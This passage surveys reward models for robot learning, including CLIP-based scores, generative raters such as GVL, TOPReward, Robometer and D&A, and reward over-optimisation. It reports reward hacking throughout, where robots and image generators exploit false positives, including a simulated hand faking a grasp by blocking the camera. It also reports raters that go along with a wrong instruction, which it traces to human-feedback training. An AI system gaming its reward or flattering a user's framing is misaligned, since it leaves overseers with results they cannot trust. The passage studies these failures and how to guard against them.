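This fine-tuning method uses two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one for the scene and one for the camera view, and a decoder that redraws pictures from their embeddings. Suppose the decoder has to draw a half-open drawer seen from the left. It gets the scene embedding from a picture of the same drawer seen from the right, and the view embedding from a picture of something else seen from the left. It can succeed only if the scene embedding records the state of the drawer and the view embedding records the camera angle.

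The loss measures the error in the redrawn picture. Other terms penalize changes in the scene embedding when only the camera moves, and changes in the view embedding when only the scene changes. A contrastive term keeps the scene embedding close to the task's instruction, to preserve what the encoder has learned about how images relate to text. After training, Zhou and colleagues keep only the scene encoder.

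Fine-tuning uses 500 images of random movements, rendered from several camera positions, so it needs no successful attempts. Training takes about two hours on one graphics card. On a real robot, fine-tuning would need several cameras filming the same moment.

After fine-tuning, the encoder separated correct pairs of images and instructions from incorrect ones much more clearly. But the training images came from random movement, in which the robot rarely completes a task. An encoder trained to match such images with "press the button" learns to recognise the button task, but not to tell whether the robot has pressed the button.

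### What each part of MARVL contributes

MARVL relies on other components to measure progress. It divides each task into stages, each with its own sentence and goal image, and moves to the next stage when the camera image is close enough to the current goal image. Within a stage, it projects the camera image's embedding toward the line from the start image to the goal image, much as goal-baseline projection does with two sentences. This shrinks changes at right angles to the line to a fifth of their size. It doesn't help when the arm moves to its pose in the goal image without touching the object, because that movement lies partly along the line.

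The robot then gets almost no reward for weak matches, meaning those that score below a threshold. The program sets the threshold so that 97% of the scores from the first 10,000 steps fall below it. The robot also gets a reward for success.

On eight Meta-World tasks, robots trained with MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with FuRL or LIV. They matched robots trained with the simulator's hand-written reward on button pressing and window closing, and outperformed them on pushing and door opening. Zhou and colleagues plot these results as learning curves and give no average success rate.

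They also removed one component at a time. Replacing the fine-tuned encoder with the original CLIP consistently lowered performance. Without the projection or the stages, the robot reached the same final success rate but took longer. Without the threshold, learning was less stable, and success at pressing the button later collapsed. Fine-tuning therefore seems to account for more of the final success, and the other components for speed and stability. But in a separate test on opening a drawer, removing the projection also lowered final success.

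It isn't obvious why the fine-tuning helps so much. If the camera stays still during an attempt, its angle can't change the order of the frames. The drawing task may matter more than separating scene from view, because it forces the embedding to record where the arm and objects are. Training the encoder to redraw pictures from a single camera position would test this.

### Tasks missing from the fine-tuning data

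LIV and FuRL were tested mostly on the tasks used to train them. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned LIV on five demonstrations of each of 20 Meta-World tasks, then tested it on 17 new tasks that looked similar but required different movements, such as closing a door instead of opening it.

Their own method keeps its encoders, DINOv2 and a small language model, frozen and trains a small transformer on top to estimate progress. Its training videos include artificial failures, made by playing a demonstration up to some point and then backward. For example, a robot picks up a cup and then seems to drop it, so the transformer has to lower its estimate. The table shows correlations (1 is perfect) on the 17 new tasks.

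| Score | Reward and time in successful videos | Order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts | Reward and time with reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| ReWiND, same demonstrations | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| ReWiND, with added robot videos | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning LIV on a hundred demonstrations of other tasks turned its useless score into a moderately good one, so a fine-tuned encoder can still generalize to new tasks. But the fine-tuned score varied more with the wording of the instruction than the original did. ReWiND, which trains a network on top of frozen encoders, worked better. It also uses different encoders, whole videos and artificial failures, so the comparison with LIV doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the encoders. Zhang and colleagues report that in early experiments,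 fine-tuning ReWiND's encoders sometimes made generalization worse.

The added robot videos, about 356,000 recordings from other robots and places, could not replace the small set from the simulator. Without that set, the correlation with time on new tasks hardly changed, but the correlation for ordering failed and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. Leaving out the artificial failures lowered the ordering correlation to 0.56. A score can look good on successful videos and still be poor at judging a learning robot's attempts. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with false positives in encoders fine-tuned on expert play.

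Robots trained with ReWiND's reward and a bonus for success reached 79% success on eight new tasks after 100,000 steps of practice, compared with about 40% for the best competing reward.

MARVL's encoder also worked in Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot and different graphics. Success stayed high without further fine-tuning but dropped sharply with the original CLIP. This suggests that the encoder learned something general about the positions of arms and objects from the 500 Meta-World images.

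The results of Krack and colleagues are less encouraging. They trained a small network on top of a frozen DINOv3, using 770 simulated attempts with the simulator's rewards. The training tasks included opening a drawer but not closing it. The network ordered 93% of frame pairs correctly on the training tasks, but only 51%, about chance, on closing the drawer. They attribute this to the simulator's reward for closing, which stays near zero until the drawer is almost shut and so gives the predictions little to match in random attempts. In expert attempts, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 on the training tasks to 0.72 on closing.

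The amount of data considered small has grown along with the reward models. *Rewarding DINO* used hundreds of recordings, while *Robometer* (2026) fine-tuned a general robot reward model on 11,000 recordings of successes and failures. In *Robometer*, training a small set of added weights worked about as well as updating the whole model and required only one graphics card.

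## Asking a generative model to rate progress instead

Robometer uses a generative vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, instead of comparing two embeddings. By 2026, much of the work on robot rewards had moved to such models, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026). A program gives the model a robot's video and the instruction, then asks how far the task has progressed.

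### One network for the video and the instruction

CLIP encodes the image and the goal sentence separately, so the sentence can't affect which details of the image the embedding keeps. A generative model puts image patches and words into one sequence and processes them together through many layers. If the goal is "the drawer is closed", information about the drawer in the image can combine with the word "closed" before the model produces a score. The model can also take in several frames, so the score can depend on what happened earlier.

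The simplest way to get a score is to ask for a percentage. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, use a probability instead. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the log probability that the next word is "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{frames } 1 \text{ to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

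If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.6 during an attempt, the score rises from −3.9 to −0.5. The model doesn't have to write a sensible number, which many open models struggle to do.

The last step still resembles a similarity score, because the network multiplies its final internal vector by a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary and computes each word's probability from these products. But that internal vector already combines the video with the instruction.

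### A measure that a stopwatch would pass

The usual measure of a progress rater is value-order correlation (VOC), from Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. They score the frames of a successful attempt and compute the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames. Let $d_i$ be the difference between frame $i$'s position in time and its position when the $n$ frames are sorted by score. Without ties,

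$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If five frames score 0, 20, 10, 60 and 100, only the second and third are out of order, so the VOC is 0.9. A perfect order gives 1, and a fully reversed order gives −1.

Progress rises with time in a successful video, so VOC can't distinguish a rater that recognises progress from one that gives every later frame a higher number, which would also score 1. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames in order, its percentages rose steadily even in failed attempts and with the wrong instruction. Their method, GVL, therefore shuffles the frames and tells the model only which one came first. Rating each frame separately didn't work either, giving a VOC of −0.08 on one dataset, compared with 0.74 for GVL.

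Networks trained to predict progress can take the same shortcut. In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues marked only the first frame's position, because a network given every frame's position could predict progress from the positions alone.

### Both kinds of score on the same videos

Ma and colleagues compared GVL with LIV on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets. When the goals were sentences, LIV's scores ordered the frames randomly, while GVL's VOC was mostly positive. For datasets without sentences, they used the last frame as the goal, and GVL did only slightly better than LIV. Using the last frame is easier for LIV because frames near the end of a video tend to look like it.

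In *VITA*, Ziakas and Russo (2025) used CLIP and GVL to score the same robot pick-and-place demonstrations. They also trained networks on top of frozen CLIP embeddings, using 2,986 similar demonstrations.

| Score | VOC |
|---|---|
| CLIP, cosine similarity to the instruction | 0.038 |
| CLIP with goal-baseline projection | 0.029 |
| Network trained on single-frame CLIP embeddings | 0.251 |
| GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.269 |
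| Network with memory, trained on CLIP embeddings | 0.773 |
| VITA, which updates a small module after each frame | 0.782 |

The generative rater clearly beat CLIP's cosine similarity, although its own VOC was low. The third row shows that CLIP's embeddings contain information about progress that cosine similarity doesn't capture. The jump to 0.77 is harder to interpret, because memory lets a network count frames as well as use earlier events, and both can raise VOC. All the CLIP rows use ViT-B/32, so a larger encoder might do better.

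Chen and colleagues compared TOPReward with other generative raters on ManiRewardBench, their collection of 130 tasks performed by real robots. On the 497 successful videos in the progress test, TOPReward had a VOC of 0.94 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. GVL had 0.32 with the same model, and Robometer had 0.86. On a different collection, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL did better than TOPReward (0.57 against 0.43). Gemini's interface adds chat formatting around the prompt, which may explain part of the gap, since chat formatting also lowered TOPReward's scores with open models.

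TOPReward also tests whether its score reflects more than elapsed time. Pairing 150 successful videos with instructions for other tasks lowered the average score from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a fall in probability from about 19% to 0.6%. The score therefore depends on the instruction, but recognising the wrong task is easier than recognising a failed attempt at the right one.

### Ranking failed attempts

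*Robometer* trained Qwen3-VL-4B on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. For successful videos, the model learned to predict how much of the video had passed. Failed attempts have no obvious progress label, so for those the model learned to choose which of two videos carried out the instruction better.

The test used 976 new recordings. The first column below gives VOC on successful videos, computed here with an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation. The second gives Kendall's tau for ordering failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. RoboReward is another trained rater, and GVL ran on GPT-5 mini.

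| Rater | VOC | Ordering of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained without comparisons or failures | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Adding comparisons and failed attempts to Robometer's training hardly changed its VOC but doubled its ability to rank attempts. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also found uneven gains, with fine-tuning improving the ordering of frames by 15% but leaving accuracy at judging completion at 69%. For training a robot whose early attempts mostly fail, the ability to rank attempts is more relevant than VOC.

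In its own paper, TOPReward looks much better at recognising failures. Chen and colleagues tested it on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, and a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer. But they used a success score that also included the probability of "False" and the answer to a separate yes-or-no question. *Robometer* tested the plain reward, on different videos.

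### Raters that assume success

In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to give rewards for each moment of a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", although the robot was actually folding it. GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that rewarded the average change in pixels between frames, so any movement would have earned a reward. The researchers attribute this to training on human feedback, which makes models unlikely to challenge what a user tells them. TOPReward's prompt also begins by stating that the robot completes the task.

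D&A, short for "describe and assess", keeps the instruction away from the model while it describes the video:

1. The model lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. In a separate call, it describes what the robot does, using the list but not the instruction.
3. In another call, it receives the description and the instruction, writes down what success would look like, and rates each moment from 0 to 1.

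On 54 attempts at 14 tasks, with half the attempts ending in failure, D&A with Gemini 3 Flash ordered attempts with a Kendall's tau of 0.67. Asking the same model directly gave 0.44, while Robometer scored 0.56 and TOPReward 0.24. A separate test with Gemini 3.7 Flash showed that the object list was essential. The full method scored 0.63 and direct questioning 0.49, but the method without the list scored 0.46 because the descriptions omitted objects or failed to identify them.

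The difference also showed up in training. A real robot that had to put fruit in a bowl kept picking up an ice cream cone instead, and succeeded 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of practice with D&A's reward, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which also gave high ratings for picking up the cone, it ended at 5%. Trained raters can make this mistake as well. In a similar experiment in *Robometer*, RoboReward often gave its highest reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. Success rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

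### Retries, setbacks and recovery

When a robot drops an object and picks it up again, its progress score should fall and then recover. In one example from *Robometer*, the Robometer model's score fell sharply when the robot dropped a marker, while RoboReward's stayed high.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) object in *ProcVLM* to using elapsed time as the training label, because a robot can spend a long time retrying a grasp without making progress. They instead divide each task into steps and assign progress within each step according to how much the image changes. The model first lists the remaining steps, then estimates progress. A failed grasp also changes the image, however, so these labels can still count it as progress.

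The table compares several raters on successful and failed attempts by real robots. The third column shows the error in locating where an attempt failed, and the last shows the time needed to rate a whole attempt. RoboDopamine is a trained rater that compares pairs of states.

| Rater | VOC on successes | Error on failures | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no reward training | 0.62 | 0.127 | 1,188 |
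| RoboDopamine-8B | 0.91 | 0.227 | 157 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.41 | 0.122 | 139 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 0.49 | 0.200 | 50 |
| ProcVLM-2B, after one successful example per task | 0.91 | 0.124 | 81 |

Without examples, the rater with the highest VOC was the worst at locating failures, and the one with the lowest VOC was the best. ProcVLM needed an example of each task to do well on both VOC and locating failures.

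In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct data on setbacks. They recorded 3,156 attempts at handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, and marked the frames where the robot made an error. Every attempt ended in success, so a score that simply rose with elapsed time would still get a high VOC on them.

Their own model, REMORA, learns to lower its estimate during these errors. It also handles stages that look alike. If a frame could show a task at 20% or 80% completion, averaging gives 50%, which is wrong in both cases. REMORA keeps both possibilities and selects the one closer to its previous estimate.

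REMORA tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier model trained on task stages. But errors make up less than 0.1% of the labelled frames in the parcel task and about 3% in the bottle task, so an average over all frames is a poor measure of how well either model handles errors.

### Seconds instead of milliseconds

*Reward-Zero* reports that scoring a frame takes 5 milliseconds with CLIP and 2 seconds with generated captions. At those speeds, scoring every step of one of Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid training runs, one frame at a time, would take 14 hours with CLIP and about 230 days with captions. Batching would shorten both.

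Generative raters save time by rating fewer moments. D&A typically rates eight frames and fills in the rest by interpolation, but it needs several calls to a large model and can run only after the attempt is over. TOPReward can score an unfinished attempt, but it needs another pass through the model for each moment. These delays matter less on a real robot, which is slow anyway, or when labelling recordings.

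A generative rater is harder to use with planners like DINO-WM, which score thousands of predicted embeddings without producing images. The rater would need an image of each predicted outcome or a way to take the embeddings directly as input.

### What better raters can't see

CLIP orders video frames poorly by progress toward a goal described in a sentence, largely because of how it compares embeddings. Networks trained on the same frozen embeddings ordered the same videos better, and so did generative raters, without any robot training. A rater that sees the whole video can also avoid confusing opening with closing, a problem with single-frame scores, as long as it doesn't simply give later frames higher ratings.

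Other failures come from the camera. Ma and colleagues used GVL to weight the training data for a real two-armed robot. Success at closing a laptop rose from 6.5 to 9 out of 10, but success at opening a drawer fell from 6 to 4. The overhead camera didn't show the drawer clearly enough to judge progress, and GVL's VOC for that task was 0.09. On Droid, the dataset used to train V-JEPA 2-AC, GVL's average VOC was −0.01, and many of the low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or a hidden arm or object. Comparing embeddings of the same images would not recover the missing information. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding force and touch sensors to detect things like an unstable grasp.

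Generative raters are prone to assuming success, and they are also imprecise about distances. Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that D&A can only measure differences that its descriptions mention. "The gripper is near the cup" may describe a gripper either 4 or 2 centimetres away. The distance between patch features can reflect that difference, so it is better suited to guiding small movements toward a goal image.

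## Whether larger encoders keep the score reliable under stronger optimisation

Rocamonde and colleagues expect better encoders to fix most of the failures they saw. They trace those failures to known weaknesses of CLIP and point out that the humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest model. If they are right, every improvement in general-purpose encoders also improves the goal score, without extra work for the person training the robot.

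They also caution that a sentence describing the goal may leave out part of what a person wants, and that this risk grows with the complexity of the task. They leave to future work the question of whether the score stays reliable when an agent is optimised to raise it. Their comparison of encoders used the same learning algorithm throughout, so it did not vary the strength of the optimiser.

### Errors on random frames and errors on chosen frames

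Most tests of an encoder, including the EPIC distances for kneeling, measure its average error on a fixed set of frames. An optimiser selects frames with high scores. A frame can score highly because the task is nearly finished or because a large encoder error has raised its score, so the selected frames tend to have larger errors than random ones.

A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose a planner compares $n$ outcomes and picks the one with the highest score. Each outcome has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score adds an independent normal error with variance $s^2$. The scores then have variance $1+s^2$, and the highest of them averages $m(n)\sqrt{1+s^2}$, where $m(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. On average, a fraction $1/(1+s^2)$ of any score is true value. The expected true value of the planner's choice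 is therefore

$$\frac{m(n)}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

With $s=1$ and 1,000 outcomes, the winning score averages 4.58, half of it true value and half error. Both halves grow with $n$, so a longer search always helps in this model. A more accurate encoder also helps.

Rare, very large errors change the result. Suppose a fraction $q$ of outcomes are false positives whose scores are huge and unrelated to their true value, while all other scores are exactly right. If any of the $n$ outcomes the planner considers is a false positive, it picks a false positive, and the true value of its choice averages 0. Otherwise it picks the best outcome, whose expected true value is $m(n)$. The expected true value of its choice is therefore $(1-q)^n\,m(n)$.

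| Outcomes compared | Perfect score | Normal error, $s=1$ | False positives, 1 in 1,000 | False positives, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 | 1.42 |

If 1 in 1,000 frames is a false positive, a test on 100 random frames has a 90% chance of containing none, and the score would look perfect. A larger encoder might cut that rate tenfold. The planner could then compare several times as many outcomes before the benefit of comparing more starts to shrink, but it would still shrink eventually.

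A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a score's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields outcomes no better than average. If the error's tail is light enough, the true value keeps rising. The paper also examines two reward models for text, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, whose scores appeared mostly light-tailed, but it does not test image encoders.

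### What the selection model leaves out

The theorem about light tails requires the error to be independent of the true value, which is doubtful for a robot. An example published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay that led to the paper by Kwa and colleagues, shows what can happen without independence. It starts with normal errors of variance 4, then sets the error to zero for every outcome whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. This makes the score more accurate, especially for the best outcomes. Yet under strong selection, the chosen outcomes come from inside that range, because only those outcomes can have a positive error. The essay gives 0 as the limit of their true value, but the correct limit is 1, because the score still favours outcomes near the top of the range. With either limit, the gain stops growing.

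The model also treats outcomes as independent random draws. But a planner that refits its search around the best candidates, or an agent that learns from earlier rewards, moves toward high scores step by step. If states near a false positive also score too highly, either one can find that false positive much sooner than random sampling would.

Goal scores based on cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the extreme failure in their theorem. Ordinary false positives can still occur, because the true value is bounded too (a drawer can't be more than fully shut), and a false positive only has to outscore the finished states that the robot can reach.

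### Larger reward models for text

The best measurements of this effect come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, then optimised text against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the true reward rose and then fell.

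They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which grows as the optimised outputs become less like the original ones. When the optimiser picks the best of $n$ answers, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimisation. If the peak is at $d=1.5$, the true reward starts to fall after about 25 answers. Halving $\beta$ while keeping $\alpha$ fixed doubles the height of the peak and moves it to $d=3$, or about 22,000 answers.

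This is the best quantitative support for the optimistic view, but there is also a second result in its favour. Gao and colleagues optimised language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger one gained less but did not exploit the reward more, and the true reward peaked at almost the same $d$ for both. A more capable agent may therefore not exploit the score more, though two model sizes are limited evidence.

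*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted similar curves to it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak in true reward depends on the amount of training data. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to this quantity, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

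These reward models learned from comparisons of the same kind of text that the optimiser later produced. A frozen CLIP or DINOv2 was not trained to compare a robot's successes and failures, so its $\beta$ could be much larger and might not shrink at the same rate as the encoder grows.

There is less evidence from robots. More planning improved results with VIP and often worsened them with R3M and ResNet50, but those encoders were all the same size, so they don't show the effect of size. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* shows that a model can recognise far more than CLIP does and still give rewards that a robot can exploit. When a robot was trained to assemble a nut using rewards from a generative vision-language model, the predicted reward rose during training but the robot never completed the task. The model gave many false positives, which the robot learned to trigger.

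### Image generators trained to raise a score

An image generator can change almost anything in a picture, so it tests a score harder than a robot arm does. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained a generator to raise its score from HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the image quality collapsed and the colours became heavily oversaturated.

They attribute part of the problem to the training algorithm, GRPO. It generates a group of images for each prompt, then subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 0.301, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.299, their scores become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 give the same result, so the generator learns as strongly from a meaningless difference as from a real one. Replacing the scores with win rates from pairwise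 comparisons kept training stable. A robot trained with GRPO on goal scores could face the same problem, because frames from one scene often have nearly equal scores.

HPSv2 had extra training on preferences, so its collapse isn't direct evidence about the original CLIP. *AR-GRPO* (2025) included the ordinary CLIP score in its reward, but it rounded the score to three levels to discourage reward hacking and combined it with several other rewards. The CLIP reward stayed roughly flat during training, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when a generator pushes that score very high.

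*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) used DINO features as a reward and kept training the reward against the generator's own images. People preferred its images on aesthetics more than 70% of the time, both over those from a generator trained on plain DINO similarity and over those from the original generator. This suggests that the features are useful but a fixed similarity isn't the best way to use them. None of these three studies shows how the outcome depends on encoder size.

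### Encoder size and altered images

Research on adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a network, does compare model sizes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on images with shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns and other visible changes. They measured how often a model misclassified an altered image after classifying the original correctly. This rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. After they separated the effects of model size and training data, ten times as much data lowered it by only half a point. The largest DINOv2 had the lowest rate, 10.3%, while most CLIP models did worse than the amount of their training data would predict.

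These changes did not use the model's gradients, which show how to alter each pixel to do the most damage. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) used them to attack three sizes of DINOv2, changing each colour value by at most 3 out of 255. The table shows how well each encoder retrieved photographs of the same building (100 is perfect) under the strongest attack. The filter in the last column reduces each colour channel to three levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.

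| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Original images | Attacked | Attacked, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 21 | 84.5 | 0.6 | 72.0 |
| DINOv2-B | 86 | 88.2 | 0.9 | 82.8 |
| DINOv2-L | 300 | 88.9 | 1.6 | 88.9 |

Encoder size gave almost no protection without the filter, but the largest encoder recovered completely with it. However, the attacks in the table were not adapted to the filter. When Belousov and colleagues adapted the attack, the smallest encoder's result fell from 72.0 to 67.6.

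Other tests of DINOv2 give mixed results on how vulnerable it is to attack. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), the smallest of three DINOv2 encoders held up best. The paper suggests that larger networks amplify small changes, but the smallest encoder was already the best at this task on unaltered images. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), which tested attacks on fake-image detectors, no attack on the DINOv2-based detector succeeded more than 62% of the time. For CLIP, *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) notes that small targeted changes still fool large models, despite earlier hopes that scale would prevent this.

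A robot's situation falls between these tests. It can't set individual pixels, and most of the ways it can change the image, such as moving its arm or blocking part of the view, resemble the visible changes that larger models handle better. But Zimmerli and colleagues chose their changes without regard to the model's responses, whereas a learning robot keeps whatever raises its score. A planner with a world model can also go wrong because it scores predicted embeddings, some of which may not match any real image. *RoboJEPA* got better results with a larger world model over a fixed encoder, so these errors did not cancel the benefit of the larger model at that level of search.

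### What the camera and the goal leave out

A goal score depends only on the camera image, so an encoder of any size will give two situations the same score if they produce the same image.

In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues cite, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips in which it did better at grasping a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. People recognise hands and balls very well, but these judges lacked information about depth, and better recognition would not have supplied it.

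Even a good encoder can learn that frames in which a robot appears to hold a ball usually show a real grasp. Suppose that is true of 95% of such frames in ordinary footage. A high score is then reasonable for one picked at random. But if it is easier for the robot to appear to grasp the ball than to grasp it, most of the high-scoring frames it produces will show no real grasp, like the other 5%. The encoder is still as accurate on ordinary footage, but that accuracy no longer applies to the robot's frames.

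The goal can also be incomplete. "The drawer is closed" doesn't mention the glass that the robot might break while closing it. If the glass is inside the drawer, a photograph of the closed drawer doesn't show it either. Even an encoder that perfectly judged whether the scene matched the sentence or photograph would give the robot the highest score after it broke the glass. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest using a model that can ask the user about a complex task before training begins. This addresses the incomplete goal, but the glass would still be hidden from the encoder.

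### Safeguards

A second camera would have exposed the false grasp, but its benefit depends on how the program combines the scores. Suppose the false grasp scores 0.95 from the front and 0.55 from the side, while a partial but real grasp scores 0.70 from both. Averaging favours the false grasp, 0.75 to 0.70, while taking the lower score favours the real one, 0.70 to 0.55. But if the program takes the lower score, one badly placed camera can hide real progress. This could happen often, since in the VIP experiments the camera affected how well the reward matched the simulator's own.

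Another option is to average the scores of several encoders, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each encoder's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the average over $k$ encoders has error variance

$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

In the selection model with $s=1$ and 1,000 outcomes, one encoder gives an expected true value of 2.29. Averaging ten encoders with independent errors raises this to 3.09, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 2.60. CLIP and DINOv2 confuse different pairs of images, so combining them might help. Averaging can't reduce errors caused by the camera's position, because all encoders that receive the same picture share them. For text, Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. In one of them, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles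 mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Limiting the optimiser is simple, but it requires knowing where to stop. Gao and colleagues added a penalty on KL divergence and found that it worked much like stopping training early, with the true reward depending only on how far the outputs had moved from the original ones. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then raise its average score without limit by very rarely producing an extreme false positive, which barely changes its KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of $n$ outputs avoids the worst form of this failure for a broad class of reward distributions.

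A stricter limit, on chi-squared divergence, does bound the gap between score and true reward, according to a result by Laidlaw and colleagues described in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. The limit prevents the new policy from making any state far more likely than the old policy did, so it is useful mainly when the old policy is already competent. That might be true of a robot that starts from good demonstrations, but not of one that starts from random movement. For image generators, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticises early stopping because it ends training before the collapse without removing the cause.

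Researchers can also fine-tune the encoder on attacked images to make it harder to fool. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that one such method for CLIP's image encoder also works for larger versions, and that the text encoder needs similar treatment. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses such encoders to measure how similar two images are, as a goal-image score does. This training targets tiny changes to pixels, so it may not help when a hand blocks the view.

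Independent checks of the outcome can catch errors that all these methods miss. Rocamonde and colleagues call independent monitoring crucial for agents trained this way. For a grasp, a force sensor or an attempt to lift the ball would be enough. The check should not become part of the reward, or the robot will learn to satisfy it too. Using the check to choose the best of many trained policies also puts some selection pressure on it, so the final evaluation needs a measurement not used in training or selection.

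### Varying the encoder and the optimiser together

Rocamonde and colleagues varied the size of the encoder, and Ma and colleagues varied the planner's budget. *CriticHack* (2026) evaluates visual rewards under robot policy optimisation. Testing whether larger encoders keep the score reliable under stronger optimisation requires varying both encoder size and optimisation strength in the same experiment, as Gao and colleagues did for text.

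A simulated kitchen would be a good place to test this. The four DINOv2 encoders come from the same training project and range from about 20 million to 1.1 billion parameters. A planner could use each encoder with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates per step, with the simulator computing the outcomes as in the VIP experiments. For every run, researchers would record the goal score reached and the robot's true progress, to separate false positives from planner failures. They would also measure each encoder's error on random frames, to see whether that error predicts the results.

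If larger encoders solve the problem, true progress with the largest encoder should keep rising as the optimisation budget grows. If they only make false positives rarer, true progress should peak and then fall for every encoder, with the peak at a larger budget for larger encoders.

Reliably detecting a drop in success from 40% to 30% would take about 350 independent runs per setting, or 5,600 across all 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues used 108 for each encoder. Some tasks should hide an important detail from the camera, such as whether the gripper is touching the handle. A larger encoder would probably help much less on those tasks than a second camera.
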